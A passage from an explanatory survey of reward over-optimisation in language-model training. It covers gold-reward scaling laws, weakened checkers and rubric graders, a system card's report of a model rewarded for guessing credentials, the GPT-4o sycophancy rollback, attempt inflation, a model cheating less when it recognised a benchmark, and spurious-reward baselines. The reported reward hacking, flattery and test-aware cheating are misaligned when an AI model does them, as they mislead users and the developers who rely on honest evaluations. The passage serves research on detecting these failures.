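| Real gain | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Overfitting | Rises | Levels off or falls | Levels off or falls |
| Over-optimisation | Rises | Rises | Levels off or falls |

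Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples. Adding training prompts helps against overfitting, but it does little against over-optimisation if the scoring procedure makes the same mistakes on the new prompts.

### How training finds the errors

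Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, even when they are wrong, so a checker that is accurate on the starting model's responses can still fail later in the run.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 30% of the time, and otherwise gives answers that the checker rejects. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In a simplified model with one parameter per answer, each update pushes an answer's parameter by the answer's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change like this:

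| Updates | Average reward | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 12.6% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 82.8% |

At first, both accepted answers gain share from the rejected ones. Once few rejected answers remain, the more common accepted answer, which is wrong in this example, gains share from the other. If the starting shares were swapped, the same updates would raise the correct answer's share from 30% to 83%.

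In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, the outcome also depended on what share of the policy's initial answers were wrongly accepted. The policy gave some such answers from the beginning in all three settings. When their share was large, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded period, but when it was small, both rose throughout.

So an error in the reward doesn't always take over, and it didn't in Zhang's runs on leaky unit tests.

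### The gold-reward experiment of 2022

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true reward at many points in a run. If the true reward is human judgement, that takes an enormous number of labels. Gao and colleagues instead replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and defined its score as the true reward.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping 10% of the comparisons for validation. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy by PPO, with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score during training. They also tried best-of-*n* sampling instead of PPO.

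The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. R measures the gain over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted better than others they tried. It has no derivation behind it, and it probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

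For best-of-*n* sampling, they found a slightly different formula, d(α − βd), and tested it more rigorously. They chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment with *n* up to 60,000, and it predicted the new scores well.

### Where the curve peaks

The slope of R is zero at the peak:

dR/dd = α − β ln d − β = 0

The gain peaks at d\* = exp(α/β − 1), where R(d\*) = βd\*. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far from the starting policy as the peak.

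With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at d\* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, where the KL divergence is 20.1 and the gain is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. The table compares this curve with the curve for a better reward model, which has β = 0.3.

| KL divergence | d | Gain, β = 0.4 | Gain, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
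| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 3.05 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 | 2.81 |

Lowering β by a quarter moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09. But the two curves are nearly the same early in the run, so a developer couldn't easily tell from the first few measurements which reward model's curve would peak later.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models had smaller values of β, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely learned anything. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

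They relate α and β to different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. When both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true score of a response with proxy score *s* is

*s* · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2. The gain is therefore smaller than it looks, but a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average, so such noise can't explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and most of β, to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps, and training will then push the policy to write answers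 that are too long.

The main limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human judges. It measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not how far people's labels differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that the formula might not hold for stronger ones.

### Newer measurements with reward models

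Direct preference methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons, and the error is half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

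Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to find out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, this gain is roughly the square root of log M or of the allowed KL divergence, whichever is smaller. They model the responses' true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, so the task is like picking the largest of many random numbers with imperfect information about them.

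Aouad and colleagues varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when they did. Returns diminish very quickly under this rule, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well, so those data don't establish the exact shape of the relationship. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train any policies. A policy that changes with every update may behave differently.

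*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did train policies, and the damage was much worse. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was right about 30% of the time. With a trained reward model as the only signal, the proxy score rose to 0.959 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%. By then the model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time. In two of the three runs, no later checkpoint was better than the starting model.

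### Newer measurements with checkers and rubrics

Programmatic checks can fail in the same way. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies tasks on which an exact program can score the reasoning process. It trained a policy for 150 steps against deliberately weakened versions of that program, while the exact version scored every rollout without affecting training. With one weakened checker, the policy's measured score on 96 held-out tasks ended at 0.940, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another checker measured only recall, the share of the required items that a response cited, so it did not penalize extra citations. The policy trained against it ended with a measured score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692, and cited 7.4 items per response instead of 6.1.

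The true scores in that experiment fell by only four to six points, and it would be risky to make much of that with 96 tasks. The gap between the measured and true scores is far larger. The same policy trained against the exact checker improved to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in the other, so the task was learnable.

Rubric rewards leave more room for error because a language model has to judge each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models then graded the policy's responses on the same rubrics.

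With the weak grader, the reward on test questions rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the grader since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it ranged from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend.

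The difference mattered on HealthBench, which is independent of both the grader and the panel. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the policy was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were much the same. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as if the answer had made them, or credited passages just for being on the right topic. The proportion of each kind of error barely changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the grader's existing weaknesses more, rather than finding new ones.

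Even a strong grader did not ensure better answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubrics and asked judges which response was better overall, the judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The model had improved on what the rubrics measured, but the rubrics left out some of what makes an answer good.

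Practitioners also see this pattern when they are not studying it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of training on one or a few graphics processors, reports failures including a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Reward hacking at a leading developer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports that some environments for teaching the model to use a computer had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments that Anthropic had held out of training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from later runs.

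The faulty script is worrying because it changed the model's behavior in held-out environments as well as in the one that contained it. According to the same document, Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in reinforcement learning environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, so a low overall rate of cheating does not rule out a serious local failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

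OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the best-known public case, in which an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

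Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

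The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and will test for sycophancy before deployment.

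The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would likely do well on both the tests and the reward. The expert testers' unease was less precise, but it was more independent of the reward.

The case is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning alone, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI gives no measurements that separate their effects.

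### Answers in place of abstentions

Even when the reward is accurate, training that raises the score can make the model worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Commonly, the model stops answering "I don't know" to questions it can't answer correctly.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.1, and a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. If a wrong answer has a penalty of *c*, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1, answering beats abstaining only when the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right.

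Accuracy scores usually have the same flaw. A model might attempt 500 of 1,000 questions and get 300 right. After training, it might attempt all 1,000, again getting 300 of the first 500 right, plus 50 of the others. Its accuracy would rise from 30% to 35%, but its wrong answers would increase from 200 to 650.

Tu and colleagues call this attempt inflation and measured it on factual questions. To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, they compared accuracy on the questions that the models at a given scale had all attempted. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

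calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets 35% right, its error is 0.55.

| Model | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error | Questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 12.5% | 0.598 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 10.5% | 0.692 | 102 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 10.0% | 0.684 | 103 |
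| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 17.5% | 0.640 | 76 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 81 |

The number of questions differs between model families, so the counts of unattempted questions are comparable only within a family.

At 14 billion parameters, abstention almost disappeared, accuracy on shared questions fell slightly, and calibration got worse. SFT on reasoning traces had nearly the same effect as reinforcement learning, and the 32-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern, so attempt inflation isn't unique to reinforcement learning. But the traces came from R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models may have inherited the tendency from it.

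The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 is more encouraging. R1 left only 81 questions unattempted, compared with V3's 480, but it was also better calibrated and 7.1 points more accurate on the questions both attempted. Its accuracy on the questions that only it attempted was modest. Like the comparison of the two models' AIME scores, this one doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

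According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only the correct answers would make it look like an improvement, but its net score, which takes wrong answers into account, is slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error.

Tu and colleagues list other problems that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Models that write long chains of reasoning may follow instructions less faithfully, and the chains can expose private information from the prompt. These problems aren't inevitable. For example, reinforcement learning has improved instruction-following when the reward included it. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting abstention and calibration alongside accuracy. This takes little extra work and would have exposed the 14-billion-parameter result immediately.

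### KL limits and early stopping

If the true reward peaks at some distance from the starting model, one remedy is to stay within that distance. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

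In the arithmetic experiment, a KL penalty ten times as strong as the ordinary one greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Accuracy ended at 79.8% instead of 31.8%, and the model copied the suggestion 42% of the time.

Developers also have to decide where to set the limit. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the limit. The theory doesn't give the limit's actual value. A limit that suits best-of-*n* sampling won't suit reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same gain in reward.

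Early stopping needs a sign that the peak has passed, and the training reward can't provide one. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require another grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy can't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, this signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The result is promising, but four runs of one 7-billion-parameter model are limited evidence, and the signal can't detect a quality that the rubric leaves out.

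### Independent graders

The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to use a grader that was not used in training, and every experiment described here did so in some form. The grader has to be independent in what it measures as well as in who runs it. The panel with rubrics missed the loss of quality that judges without rubrics detected, and the A/B tests of GPT-4o had one of the same weaknesses as the reward.

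Tests for cheating are also less reliable if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating on a recognisable test is weak evidence about cheating elsewhere.

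### Rewards that are harder to fool

Improving the reward has the best experimental support, because it can produce a real gain, while the other remedies mostly limit losses. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, replacing the weakened checkers with the exact one turned a decline into a gain of 14 points. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its grader kept improving after the one trained with GPT-4o-mini had begun to decline.

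Exact checks are often expensive, so it would help to apply them to only a few responses. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* reports that checking 5% of the answers was enough to prevent the collapse on arithmetic, as long as the method used those checks to correct the reward model's scores on the rest. Accuracy reached 98.1%, the same as with every answer checked. Replacing the reward model's score with the true one on only the checked 5% did not help, and accuracy ended at 32.0%. The saving is smaller than the 5% figure suggests, because the reward model needed 4,096 checked answers before training began. Including those, the method used 5,384 checks, compared with 25,600 for checking everything. Checking 20% of the answers and training only on those took about as many checks and learned almost as fast.

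Another approach is to retrain the reward model during the run on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd · ln *k* to the final gain. At the peak of the first illustrative curve, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues left testing it to later work.

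When a reward has several components, Verma recommends making the other components depend on correctness, so a model can't earn much for style or tool use if its answer is wrong. This works only if the correctness check is accurate.

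## What the model could already do: baselines, answer format and random rewards

A gain is the difference between two scores, so if the starting score understates what the model can already do, a gain can appear even when training taught the model nothing. This can easily happen with language models, because a model may solve a problem correctly and still score zero if it doesn't put the answer where the checker looks for it.

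In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

### A gain from random rewards

Shao and colleagues used GRPO throughout and changed only the reward rule. In the random condition, every response had a 50% chance of getting a reward of 1, whatever it contained. In the incorrect condition, they found problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that wrong answer. In the format condition, they rewarded any response with something inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that marks a final answer.

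| What earned the reward | Gain | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The model started at 49.4%. These figures are from the June 2025 version of the paper, and the final version, from February 2026, gives the same gains as the June version for both random and correct rewards. Lambert, a co-author of the paper, gave lower early figures in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published in May 2025. There the gains were 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

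The baseline identity implies that random rewards should have left the score roughly where it was. A single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain, because Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7, and all of them led to similar gains at different speeds. With a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and nothing changed.

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. But on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

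### The starting score

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models, and found that most of the papers had significantly understated the starting scores. In several cases, the score a paper reported after training was lower than the untrained model's score in a better test.

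They suspected ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable prompt, a program that failed to find the answer in the response, the wrong temperature or too low a limit on response length. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the standardised score was 64.3%, about 15 points above the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues had used. Two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8%.

Even higher starting scores are possible. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher when the prompt included meaningless filler text, of the kind designers use to test page layouts, along with the question. The filler beat every established prompt the team tried, including Qwen's own.

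Removing the chat template from the prompt worked better still. A chat template is the special markers that developers put around each turn of a conversation. A base model hasn't been instruction-tuned on text in that form, and the markers can interfere with its answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, always picking the most likely next token, solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

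The table subtracts each of these starting scores from the trained models' scores.

| Test of the untrained model | Starting score | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues' original prompt | 49.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| Standardised evaluation | 64.3 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Filler text in the prompt | 68.8 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| No chat template | 72.2 | 6.3 | −1.4 |

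One reader of the audit objected that this kind of subtraction mixes two test setups. An improved setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or untrained, in which case the original gain would be correct. Checking this would require testing both models in the improved setup.

Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained models. They also repeated their main point that if different test settings can raise the score as much as training does, a higher score after training is poor evidence that the model reasons better. The reader accepted this and concluded that the audit showed the papers' evidence was insufficient but didn't prove their conclusions false.

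The audit alone can't show how large the true gain is, because reported scores for trained models can be wrong too. Tu and colleagues retested several trained models with matched settings. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with a reported 46.7%. Another model scored 85.7% on a set of AMC competition problems, up from a reported 79.3%. Some of the original figures used different sampling settings or ways of averaging, so these differences measure how sensitive the scores are to the setup.

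### Answer format

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated getting the right answer from putting it in the required format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and graded its responses in two ways. Strict grading used the same rule as the reward, which required the correct number inside an answer tag or a box. Lenient grading accepted a correct final number anywhere.

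In one example, the starting model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left out the tag. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tag. Strict grading counts this as a gain, but lenient grading doesn't.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Responses with a tag or box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
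| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The strict score more than tripled, while the lenient score rose by only 3.3 points. The percentages and their confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems. That would mean 15 more successes under strict scoring and four more under lenient scoring, and an increase of four is well within random variation.

The last row comes from an experiment on the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents those activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a line break. Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout the run.

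Training mostly strengthened features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the edges of LaTeX formulas, and it weakened features that responded to things like the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then steered the starting model by adding the strengthened features to its activations at a late layer, without changing any parameters. They report that this recovered around 80% of the gain in strict accuracy, although in their table the steered model scores slightly higher than the trained one. Adding random directions had no comparable effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced the strict score to zero.

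The run had seemed to level off only because the learning rate had decayed. Du and colleagues restarted it with a constant rate for 2,000 more steps, and lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. Strict accuracy was also 40.8%, because 98.3% of responses now had the tag or box. Better formatting could add almost nothing more, so any further gain would have to come from more correct answers. The lenient gain of 10.8 points is about 13 problems out of 120, which is encouraging but imprecise.

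Another test suggests that training affected more than format. Removing a small set of arithmetic features from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model reproduced only a small part of the gain from training. Equivalent tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

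Data from the same study are relevant to the objection to the audit. Du and colleagues tested models before and after training, with and without a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Before training, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After training, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
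| After training, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

The setup doesn't add the same amount to every model's score. On GSM8K, including examples in the prompt raised the score by 35.2 points before training but lowered it by 2.8 points afterwards. Giving each model the prompt that suits it better removes nearly all of the training gain on GSM8K (from 36.4 points to 1.2), but only about a third of the gain on the harder MATH-500 (from 25.4 to 16.2).

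### Reasoning in code

Format can't fully explain the random-reward result, since rewarding any boxed answer raised the score by 13.8 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Shao and colleagues found that training also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to write its solution as a Python program, which it can't run, and then predict the output. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards, including after training on random rewards.

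Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. If those two rates stayed fixed, a 65% share of code would give

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%

which is exactly the starting score. A 90% share would give 57.6%, and even a 100% share would give only 60.9%. The shift towards code can therefore explain at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points, unless training also made each kind of answer more accurate. The calculation may even be too generous, because the model might write code mainly for problems that it finds easier.

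Prompting alone can produce the shift. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points. Llama and OLMo models have no equally useful habit of this kind to strengthen, which would help explain why random rewards did so little for them.

### Questions the model had seen

A model may also do well on a benchmark because its pretraining data included the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for this by showing models the first 60% of each question and checking whether they could write the rest word for word.

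| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

It's hard to see how a model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions without having seen them. Comparing the two AIME years is especially useful because the questions are similar in style, but the 2025 ones are newer than the model. Each year has only 30 questions, so 20% is six questions. Qwen3 base models showed the same pattern, with the 14-billion-parameter version completing 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions.

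Tu and colleagues scored the final answer instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 questions and 0.0% of 2025 AIME questions correctly when shown only the first 80% of each question. The 0.0% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because in *Reasoning or Memorization?* the model solved only 16.7% of the 2025 AIME questions when shown them in full. Llama's low scores on partial questions are also uninformative, since the base model solved only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 questions in the same setup.

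Tu and colleagues ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to check whether Qwen models are just good at completing text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions exactly and the Llama model 19.9%, so Qwen's advantage is specific to mathematics. The test can miss contamination. Lambert suspects that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions with the numbers changed, and a model trained on those might not reproduce the original wording.

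This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that random rewards raised the score by bringing back memorised answers. To test that, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems from random numbers, so no model can have memorised them.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers are often long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the reward gave partial credit. For a response *a* and a correct answer *b*, it was

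r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,586.5, the reward is about 0.75. If the model is off by 100, it still gets about 0.49.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer. When the reward was reversed, performance collapsed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's general strength in mathematics, explains the gain on MATH-500.

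The experiment shows only that random rewards don't reliably improve Qwen at long arithmetic. Besides being novel, RandomCalculation has a different kind of problem and a different reward from MATH-500, and writing a program without running it may help Qwen less when the answer is a long decimal. Any of these other differences could have removed the gain.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5 and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what the study needs to show, because a model could also start getting a question right by formatting its answer properly.

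### How clipping turns noise into a push

None of these explanations accounts for how random rewards could move the model in a useful direction. The final version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping.

Suppose a token's advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its probability ratio has clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favors, it gets no further push. The table shows the push on the ratio.

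| Current ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| From 0.8 to 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The random pushes cancel within the limits, but outside them the average push is back towards the range. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, so it can be pushed back up or down. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never exceed the upper limit, so its average push is upwards or zero. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

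This raises the score only if the responses the model favours are usually right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's favoured responses on MATH-500 usually are, whether because of memorised solutions, reasoning in code or real skill. The bias also arises only in runs that take more than one gradient step per batch. Lambert reports that removing the clipping supported this account by showing that clipping had made code reasoning more common and so raised the scores.

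Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a random payoff. Both options had the same average payoff. Training with REINFORCE did not systematically push the policy towards either option, but training with GRPO pushed it towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start.

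They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that fits the policy's probability ratios to differences in reward. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, which both clip. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another, so the drift doesn't reliably help even on the model where Shao and colleagues found it.

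Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this explanation. They derive a limit on the clipping bias and argue that the bias is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping mainly lowers the policy's entropy, meaning its responses become less varied, and lower entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, so they reject contamination of the Qwen-Math models as a sufficient explanation.

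Their Llama result conflicts with those of Shao and colleagues and of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, where random rewards gave Llama little or no benefit. If the outcome depends on the seed, as Oertell and colleagues found, studies with few runs could easily get conflicting results. Both sides agree that clipping makes the policy more confident in what it already tends to write, but they disagree about whether that is enough to explain the higher scores.

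### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine when surprising results like this one hold. They hypothesize that weak or wrong rewards work when the model is already good at the task. They call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it with pass@k.

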